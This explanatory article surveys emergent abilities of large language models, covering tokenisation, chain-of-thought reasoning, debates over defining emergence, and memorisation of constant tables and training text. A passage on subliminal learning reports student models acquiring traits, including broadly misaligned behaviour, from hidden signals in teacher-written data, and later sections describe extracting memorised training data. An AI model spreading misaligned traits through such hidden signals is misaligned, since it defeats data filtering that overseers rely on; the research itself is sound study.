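# Unexpected abilities of large language models, including the recall of memorised tables through reasoning

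## How language models are trained, store knowledge and reason

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. Their developers train them on large amounts of text, and the trained models can answer questions, translate, write code and solve mathematical problems. Some of these abilities surprised the developers, who had not designed or listed them in advance.

Someone asks a language model what the characters 48 65 6C 6C 6F spell. The model has no search engine and cannot run code, but it answers "Hello". The characters are hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that uses the digits 0 to 9 and then A to F for ten to fifteen. Computers store data in bytes, groups of eight binary digits (bits), and two hexadecimal digits represent one byte, so the string holds five bytes. To turn them into letters, the model needs ASCII, a standard that pairs 128 numbers with characters and control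 signals.

| Byte in hexadecimal | 48 | 65 | 6C | 6C | 6F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal value | 72 | 101 | 108 | 108 | 111 |
| ASCII character | H | e | l | l | o |

Arithmetic gives the value of the first byte, 4 × 16 + 8 = 72, but calculation alone can't show that 72 means a capital H, because that is a convention. ASCII works here as a lookup table, a list of precomputed values read off by position, and a model without tools can use it only if it has memorised it. Decoding can still mix recall with calculation, since a model that had stored only the code for "a" (61 in hexadecimal) could count forward through the alphabet to the other lower-case letters.

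### Tokens and the forward pass

Before a model receives this string, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes, and replaces each one with a number. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as one token, while rare strings remain split into several. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives an average of about 0.7 words per token for that model. Code breaks into smaller pieces than prose. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that, with the tokenizer of the recent model Qwen3.8, single-byte tokens make up 18% of English web text and 31% of code.

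As a side effect, tokens hide spelling. The token for a whole word is a number, and a model can learn which letters the word contains only through training. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a model with 27 billion parameters from word-piece tokens to bytes. On tests such as counting and reversing Chinese characters, the byte version scored 25–37% and the original 6–23%, both without written reasoning. Access to the bytes helped, but scores remained low, so tokenisation was clearly only part of the problem.

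Most current models use some form of the transformer, a network design from 2017. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and adds a code for the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions into every vector, and a feed-forward step transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next token. Each run of the network is called a forward pass.

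### Pretraining and what it leaves behind

The parameters are the numbers that determine what each layer does. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them in 96 layers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion. The model uses 37 billion of them for any one token. As of July 2026, the largest model with downloadable parameters was Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion.

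Training starts from random parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model is given real text and predicts each next token. The penalty for a prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.01 for a confident correct prediction (*p* = 0.99) and about 4.6 for a very poor one (*p* = 0.01). An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. GPT-3 was trained this way on 300 billion tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion.

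Pretraining stores facts in the model's parameters rather than in a list. The parameters give "Paris" a high probability after "the capital of France is", and "H" a high probability after a request to convert the byte 48. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from these parameters, without search or other tools. Brown and colleagues measured it with TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone and 71.2% when the prompt also included sample questions and answers, and accuracy rose smoothly with the number of parameters. Stored knowledge also depends on the tokens through which the model learned it. After the conversion in *One Byte, One Token*, the model did not fully recover its knowledge of how Chinese characters sound and how many strokes they have.

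The training objective does not specify any skills. But text is largely a record of people doing things, and many next tokens are hard to predict without being able to do the same things. The reliable way to put a high probability on the right number after "48 plus 76 is" is to add. Likewise, knowing the ASCII table helps to predict a page that prints bytes beside the letters they stand for, and being able to translate helps to predict the French version printed under a sentence. Training keeps whatever adjustments lower the penalty, so a model tends to accumulate any skill that improves its predictions across enough text and that its network can carry out. This explains why skills appear without being specified, but not which ones will appear or whether a given skill will be a general procedure or a set of memorised cases.

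Arithmetic was an early test of whether language models calculate answers or recall them. Given sample problems in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions, about a quarter of four-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it probably missed some copies, but hardly enough to explain the 80.2% score. The model also often failed to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than recall.

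### Learning a task from the prompt

GPT-3 could also pick up a task from examples in its prompt (the text that a user supplies), an ability further from its training objective. The user writes some solved cases, then an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters.

Brown and colleagues invented tasks to test whether models could learn something unfamiliar from examples in the prompt. In one, the model had to recover a word with random symbols inserted between its letters, such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8% of these from an instruction alone, 45% with one example and 67% with many. Larger models gained more from examples. However, GPT-3 recovered fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards, no matter how many examples it had.

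Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns such a task on the spot or recognises something like it from pretraining. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, called the ability surprising because nobody had explicitly pretrained models to learn from examples. They explain it as a by-product of predicting long documents. To continue a document well, a model has to infer what the document is about, and the same inference picks out what a set of examples has in common. They reproduced the effect in small models trained on artificial data with this structure. On this view, the examples mostly select among things the model has already learned, and a later test also suggests this. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) used artificial languages drawn at random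 from simple grammar rules, so that no model could have seen them before. Every language model in the test predicted the next token worse than an n-gram model, which counts what tends to follow the last few tokens.

### Why written steps help

A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, 96 in GPT-3, however hard the question is. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, all the steps have to fit within those layers. A wider network can do more calculations in parallel, but according to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), its width would probably have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length to overcome this limit.

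A model can get around this by writing a chain of thought, which is text that works towards the answer before giving it. Every token the model writes becomes input for the next forward pass, so a result from the last layer re-enters at the first layer and the next pass can build on it. The text also stores intermediate results. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare each written token to "a kind of recurrent state". In the opening example, a model can write "48 is H", then "65 is e", and so on. Each line takes one lookup, and at the end the model only has to copy out the letters.

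Theorists have made the gain precise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, model a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Without written steps, it can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* gates can solve. How many steps a model writes matters a great deal:

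- If the steps grow only with the logarithm of the input's length, they add little or nothing.
- If they grow in proportion to the input, Merrill and Sabharwal show, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that updates an internal state with each symbol it reads. Without steps it cannot do this in general, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.
- If they grow as a polynomial in the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

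These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with some setting of its parameters. They don't establish whether training finds that setting, so Li and colleagues also trained small transformers. The models learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number, a task that splits into parallel parts, without writing out steps. Composing permutations and repeatedly squaring a number do not split up this way. On these tasks, transformers without a chain of thought needed many layers or failed, while shallow ones that wrote out their steps succeeded.

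Chain-of-thought prompting came before most of this theory. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added eight worked examples to the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out, without changing the models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9% and that of GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%. Small models got worse because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Other researchers found in the same year that simply telling a model to think step by step also helped.

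Wei and colleagues also tried to isolate the cause, using LaMDA, another Google model. When LaMDA wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer, it did about as well as with no steps. The second result showed that the benefit did not come merely from recalling relevant knowledge. Both results fit the account above, since dots contain no intermediate results and steps written after the answer come too late to use. Wei and colleagues concluded more broadly that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, since PaLM already had the ability to solve these problems and the usual tests had not shown this.

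A harder version of the "Hello" example shows the contrast. Nicholas Carlini (2024) tested models on uuencode, an old format for sending files as text, in which each character stands for its ASCII code minus 32 and four characters make three bytes. In one transcript the model answered "Hello, World!", and in another the answer was "test123". Both guesses were plausible but wrong. In a third, the model worked through the string, starting from the recalled fact that H is 72 in ASCII, so the line must hold 72 − 32 = 40 bytes. Its output contained all three numbers that the test looked for. The models also differ in other ways, so this illustrates the contrast but is not a controlled comparison.

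### Reasoning models

After pretraining, a model only continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Since 2024, they have also used this later training to produce reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent reasoning model, but the company kept the model's reasoning text and training method private.

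*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a preliminary version of R1, from DeepSeek-V3 on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A simple program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the required markers, and training then favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives, while its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. DeepSeek had not taught it these habits at this stage. Much of the model's ability still came from pretraining, and Marjanović and colleagues count a strong pretrained model among the conditions for such training to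 succeed. They also found that, for each problem, R1's accuracy fell once its reasoning passed a certain length.

Current models can decode far more than five bytes. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) reports a test in which models had to change small compiled programs by editing the raw bits. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 491 of 500 runs when given only the bits. Other models did much better when they also had a listing that translated the bits into readable instructions, because decoding the bits on their own used up output tokens. When every model was limited to 32,768 output tokens, all of them succeeded in more runs with the listing than without it.

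## What it means to call an ability emergent

People use "emergent" to mean at least four different things. Some mean that nobody trained the model for the ability, others that large models have it and small ones don't, and others that informed people did not predict it. Still others mean that the model had the ability before anyone noticed, and that it was discovered only through elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools or extra training to bring out what a model can already do. Famous examples tend to fit several of these meanings, but each can apply without the others.

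| Meaning | A case that fits this meaning and not the rest |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained for it | GPT-3's answers to general-knowledge questions |
| Small models lack it, large ones have it | Eight-digit addition in models trained to write out the steps |
| Informed people did not predict it | Instruction following in a model with 11 billion parameters |
| Nobody noticed it until someone elicited it | Exam knowledge in a model that can't handle the answer format |

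GPT-3's developers did not train it to answer quiz questions, but its ability to do so was otherwise unremarkable. Smaller versions could answer some of them, scores rose smoothly with model size, and the questions needed no special prompting.

Researchers deliberately trained LaMDA models to do long addition by writing down the intermediate steps of eight-digit sums. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that the written steps helped only models with about 40 million parameters or more.

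Early evidence made instruction following seem to require a larger model than it does. In one experiment, training on tasks phrased as instructions lowered the scores of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Another team soon succeeded with an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design.

The exam case is partly hypothetical. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained small models on text that included some multiple-choice exam questions. Many of the models then scored near 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because they did not produce answers in the required format. Suppose such a model does know the material. The model is small, and its developers trained it to have that knowledge and expected it to, but its score will stay low until someone changes the prompt. PaLM's skill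 at word problems, revealed by chain-of-thought prompting, is a real example of late elicitation, though it also fits other meanings of "emergent".

### The 2022 definition

Wei and colleagues gave "emergent ability" its usual technical meaning, an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. They relied on published scores, mainly for five families of models, and plotted them against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. They called a task emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. They also called prompting and training techniques emergent if they helped large models but had no effect on small ones or made them perform worse.

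| Task or technique | Model family | Training compute (operations) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion |
| Chain of thought on mathematical word problems | LaMDA | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
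| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion |

These are the scales at which a score began to rise, and a model of that size may still be bad at the task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that GPT-3 scored 1% on three-digit addition with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion, and 80% at its full size, about thirteen times larger. OpenAI had trained no GPT-3 model between the last two sizes, so nobody knows how steeply the score rises between them.

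The Word in Context task is the survey's best evidence that experts failed to predict an ability. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues, who had built GPT-3, suggested that its design or its next-token objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later beat chance without that change because it was much larger, although its 62-billion-parameter version had not.

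Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This follows from the definition only if the forecaster extends the same performance curve used to identify the ability. A forecaster with a different measure, or a theory of how the ability arises, might still predict it. Wei and colleagues also called the tasks unpredictable because nobody had explicitly included them in pretraining, but developers can expect an ability they didn't train for.

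A threshold such as "13 billion parameters" applies to one family of models and its training data, and another family may gain the same ability at a much smaller size. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Better training data is one likely reason.

### The argument from scoring

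In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Their argument starts from the pretraining penalty, −log *p* per token. Researchers have found that its average falls smoothly as models grow, roughly as a power law:

*L*(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α, with α negative,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *c* is a constant. The probability of getting one token right is then about e^(−*L*). If an answer has *k* tokens, all of them must be right, and errors are independent, the probability of a fully correct answer is that number to the power *k*, or e^(−*kL*). For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

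| Penalty per token | Probability that a token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.11 | 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens on average but barely changes the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more and lifts the score by 32 points. The score rises most steeply when the penalty per token falls to about 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of tokens in the answer. At a penalty of exactly 0.1, a ten-token answer is right 37% of the time. Scores on longer answers therefore start to climb only in larger models, even though nothing sudden happens inside any of them.

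Small tests can hide a weak ability. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, and readers of the results will conclude that it lacks the ability. Multiple-choice scoring can make gradual improvement look sudden. A question counts as wrong until the right option becomes the most probable one, so the score for that question stays at zero while the option's probability slowly rises, then jumps to full marks.

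Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the GPT-3 family, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They changed only how they scored the models' outputs. Performance jumped under exact scoring, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens would have to change to make an answer right. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact accuracy. Exact accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

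They also looked at where the published jumps came from. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed by hand appeared under just two scores, exact match and multiple choice. For LaMDA, the one family whose outputs they could rescore, the jumps under multiple choice disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also deliberately produced jumps in image models. A small network that reconstructs pictures improved smoothly with size but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they counted only reconstructions below a certain error.

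Schaeffer and his colleagues concluded cautiously that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer was less guarded in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

The arithmetic is correct, and it is the first explanation to suspect when scores jump on an exact-match test. But it only addresses the claim that large models have abilities that small ones lack. An ability that grows smoothly can still be one that nobody trained for, and it can go unnoticed if nobody tests for it.

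### What smoother scores leave unexplained

One objection is that people often need exact answers. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Similarly, common checksum programs use a table of 256 constants, and a single wrong entry can spoil the result. By the same formula, a model that recalls each entry with 99% reliability will produce a perfect table about 8% of the time. To do so 90% of the time, it needs about 99.96% reliability per entry. For users, the ability to recite the whole table therefore appears late and quickly, even if accuracy on single entries improves smoothly. Single-entry accuracy is still the better guide for predicting the ability.

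Berti and colleagues also find faults in the tests. Some of the smooth curves for GPT-3 use a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. Part of the BIG-Bench analysis used a formula that divides the total rise in score by the typical step between neighbouring models, with a cutoff of 100. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. But the 92% figure does not depend on the cutoff, since it comes from Wei's own list.

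A jump that still appears under a smooth score would be a stronger objection. Researchers have reported several, of uneven quality. In one, scores for French-to-English translation jumped under BLEU, which gives partial credit for matching phrases. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU is itself a sharp measure, which reacts strongly to small changes in the error rate, so this example is weak evidence.

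Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text and trained models on the mixture. When the biographies made up too small a share of the text, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share, or above a certain model size, the models began to learn the biographies. The change was also sharp in the penalty on unseen text, one of the smoothest measures available, which makes it harder to dismiss as a product of the scoring method. The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which training uses wherever doing so lowers the total penalty most. The model therefore stores rare facts only when it has capacity to spare.

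Berti and colleagues also report contrary evidence from Sun and Wang, who analysed the scores of 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. Scores rose gradually, sometimes in waves, and on a few tests they declined among the largest models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

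### Thresholds in pretraining loss

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring progress by size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead used pretraining loss, which is the average penalty per token. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested them on twelve tasks after about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

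Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tasks, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss reached about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This explains how a small model trained for a long time can have an ability that a larger one lacks.

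They also rescored the exam questions using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve somewhat before 2.2, but a model can achieve that without learning any answers, by spreading its probabilities more evenly instead of being confidently wrong. Past the threshold, however, scores climb gradually. The results are therefore good evidence that an ability can stay at zero for a long time while prediction improves in small steps, and weaker evidence that the ability then appears suddenly.

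The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text, tokenizer and network design. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models on an artificial task, where all sizes except the smallest gained an ability at about the same loss. But models with similar loss can still differ in ability. Elhady and colleagues, whom Berti and colleagues summarise, continued training the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2 in other languages. One version saw only the new language, and another also saw 20% English. The two ended up predicting the new language almost equally well, but their scores on multiple-choice tests differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the version with English jumped eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the version without English made no such jump. The version without English had lost most of its ability to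 learn from examples in the prompt, and its loss on Basque text did not reflect this.

### Runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling curves use a single training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. They therefore can't show how results vary with the seed, a number that fixes the random parameters from which training starts. To study this variation, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, with 200 runs at each size that differed only in the seed.

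At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that could do the longer sums and those that could not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A plot of one run per size will therefore jump wherever a failed run is followed by a successful one, and a plot made with other seeds may jump elsewhere or show a smooth line. The two groups remained separate under a continuous score, the penalty on the worst token in each answer.

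The same split appeared in a real language model. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer 80 times, and retrained each copy on web news mixed with 10% exam questions. Some copies learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the rest stayed near zero. With 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 copies learned it. Resetting only the last part of a network takes less compute than retraining the whole model, but it gives weaker evidence of how far full-size runs would diverge.

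Performance can jump in each training run while the average over many runs rises smoothly, so Sun and Wang's gradual curves across thousands of models are compatible with sharp changes in individual models.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the networks for the cause. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a good deal between seeds.

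Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, several attention heads (units in each layer that select which earlier tokens to draw on) went from spreading their attention evenly to following a clear pattern. One selected the previous token and another the place to copy from. When Baherwani and colleagues forced the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy onto the earlier one, it could do most of the task. This resembles elicitation, but the patterns came from the later copy, so the earlier one lacked a working part and did not have a hidden ability.

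Abrupt changes during training can occur in small models, and some can be predicted. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes an abrupt shift from fragments to coherent words in a model with 3.6 million parameters trained on Shakespeare. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Pythia with 1 billion parameters on a grammar test rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next, also appear suddenly, but *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when a model will acquire them. The formula uses the batch size (how many sequences the model processes per update) and the length of each sequence, and it held up across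 three random seeds.

### A stricter definition from complexity science

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think the argument about curves is about the wrong question. In physics and biology, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter description is enough to predict what it will do. For example, engineers can describe flowing water by its pressure and mass without tracking molecules. The change need not be abrupt or surprising.

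For a language model, they would therefore require evidence about the network's internals: a small number of variables that explain the behaviour, so that a researcher who knows them can ignore the individual parameters. They list five signs, of which at least some should be present:

- a new internal organisation that appears as the system grows;
- a rapid change of organisation, as in a phase transition;
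- compressed internal representations that the model actually uses;
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- use of what the model learned on one task to solve different ones.

They set a high standard for calling a language model's ability emergent because these models take in so much from outside. Water molecules are simple and all alike, so any complex pattern in their flow is new. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters separately to fit an enormous record of human knowledge, so a complex ability may just be a copy of complex data. They also point out that a program that works only once its last part is in place will improve suddenly, even though nothing emergent has happened.

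Few of the usual examples pass. Three-digit addition in GPT-3 fails because the evidence for it was a benchmark curve. Unless the model regenerates the constants from the rule that defines them, reciting a memorised table would fail especially clearly, because storing constants one by one involves no compression. Krakauer and colleagues consider two language-model cases more promising. In one, a sharp fall in loss coincided with the appearance of internal structure for syntax. In the other, OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board. They still hold back, because a later study described the Othello representation as a large bag of separate rules, and the evidence that the model uses it to choose moves was weak. The only case they accept outright is a different kind of network, a convolutional one.

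Stronger candidates have appeared since. Berti and colleagues describe work by Yang and colleagues on puzzles in which a model must continue a pattern such as ABA with unfamiliar tokens. Some attention heads turn the tokens into abstract variables, others continue the pattern over those variables, and a last group turns the result back into a token. A simple decoder could identify the variable with over 98% accuracy for tokens it had not been trained on. The mechanism appeared in three families of models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, while the GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion, lacked a robust version of it. This case comes close to meeting both the strict definition and the 2022 one. The attention patterns in Pythia also provide some evidence, since changing them changed the model's behaviour. Nobody has looked for such mechanisms behind most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

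The strict definition is good for deciding what a model has learned. It is less useful for predicting what the next model will be able to do, because a memorised skill can matter just as much in practice as any other.

### Ability or side effect

All these definitions assume that there is an ability to be classified. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported a case where that is doubtful. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student came to prefer owls too. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, which reports that the student picked up the trait even after the researchers had filtered out references to it. Students also picked up broadly misaligned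 behaviour this way. According to Nature Asia, the effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

Nobody trained the student model to change how often it chose the word "owl", and the change surprised the people who found it. But an ability is normally something a model can do when given a task, with some standard of success. The student could already write the word, so the change was in a tendency rather than a skill.

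Later work makes the effect look more like an accident of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it mainly in two open models. LoRA is a method of further training that saves computation by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. The transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the opening instruction used in training, and in 13% when tested without one. The rate before training was 9%.

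The transfer of a trait from teacher to student can be a by-product of training and still count as an ability, since learning from examples in a prompt is probably a by-product too. But users can rely on a model to learn from examples across many tasks. When Nief and colleagues instructed a teacher to fill its answers with love for an animal, whether the student picked this up depended on the LoRA rank, the prompt and the animal. The student picked it up for wolves and eagles but not for dolphins. On this evidence, "unexpected side effect" is the better name, at least for open models. Cloud and colleagues found the transfer reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but the LoRA explanation remains untested there because OpenAI does not disclose how it carries out such training.

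## How models memorise and recite tables of reference data

Reciting a table of constants is clearly an ability, because anyone can check the result digit by digit. Many algorithms use such a table, usually written in hexadecimal. The checksum algorithm CRC-32 has 256 constants of 32 bits each. The encryption standard AES has the S-box, a table of 256 bytes. MD5, which turns any text into a 128-bit fingerprint called a hash, has 64 constants of 32 bits. Developers don't set out to teach a language model these numbers, but pretraining rewards memorising them.

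A table like this must be the same everywhere, since two programs with different constants would get different results from the same file. Programmers therefore copy it from project to project, so the same digits appear in the same order in many code files, probably thousands for the best-known tables. Some files don't list the constants. A guide to CRC-32 by the programmer Michaelangel007 (2022) distinguishes programs that apply a formula from programs that look values up in a table. Some combine the two, such as a CRC-32 file in Mozilla's code index, Searchfox, that builds its tables from the formula. Pretraining text can therefore teach a model the constants, the formula, or both.

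If a model cannot predict the digits of the CRC-32 table and gives each of the sixteen hexadecimal digits the same probability, its penalty is −log(1/16), or about 2.8, per digit. The table has 2,048 digits, so each copy adds about 5,700 to the total penalty. A model that has memorised the table avoids almost all of this penalty on every copy in the training text.

### What GPT-2 had memorised

Early evidence that language models can recite meaningless strings came from GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. For *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), researchers generated 600,000 samples from the model, inspected 1,800 suspicious ones and confirmed 604 as memorised text. These included 21 random-looking sequences with at least 50 bits of entropy, making each at least as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin tosses. One was a UUID, an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits,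 which occurred in only one training document. Another was 87 characters long and occurred ten times in a single document.

No rule produces these strings, so GPT-2 can't have calculated them, which makes them clearer evidence of memorisation than a mathematical constant. The researchers also got GPT-2 to reproduce an entire 1,450-line file of code, starting from one memorised snippet.

Researchers tested how much repetition GPT-2 needed to memorise text by using a document that listed Reddit links, some of them many times. Each link contained a random six-character code. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, but not the examples that appeared 17 and 8 times. The 345-million-parameter version reproduced about half of the links, and the 117-million-parameter version reproduced none without a further hint. The threshold would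 differ for another model or kind of text, but a popular table of constants should be far above it.

The researchers also asked GPT-2 for the digits of pi, and the number it got right depended heavily on how they asked:

| Prompt | How the next tokens were chosen | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| "3.14159" | Most probable token each time | 25 |
| "3.14159" | Search over several continuations at once | 500 |
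| "pi is 3.14159" | Most probable token each time | 799 |
| "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159" | Most probable token each time | 824 |

GPT-2's parameters were the same in all four cases, so it had already stored the later digits of pi when the first attempt produced only 25. Having a fact stored in the parameters (encoding) is therefore different from being able to produce it when asked (recall). The researchers saw the same thing in 273 other memorised samples. GPT-2 could not reliably repeat any of them from the short piece of web text that had first led GPT-2 to produce it, but it repeated nearly all of them when given everything that came before the memorised part in the training data.

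Later work found far more memorised text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) covers nine open models whose training text is public, so a program can search it for 50-token matches. The researchers extracted over 30 million different 50-token sequences from GPT-Neo, which has 6 billion parameters.

### How much a parameter can hold

Extraction gives only a lower bound on what a model has stored. To measure the upper limit, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random tokens. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting it only by memorising it. They define the amount of information that a model has memorised about a dataset *x* as

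mem(*x*) = *H*(*x*) − *H*(*x* | model),

where *H*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the data, and *H*(*x* | model) is the length that remains for someone who has the model. For random tokens both are easy to obtain. A token drawn evenly from *V* possibilities carries log₂ *V* bits, and the trained model's own probabilities give the length that remains.

As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the total amount their models memorised rose and then levelled off. The plateau grew in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained with 16-bit numbers averaged 3.51 bits per parameter and those trained with 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83, so doubling the precision raised the average by less than 10%.

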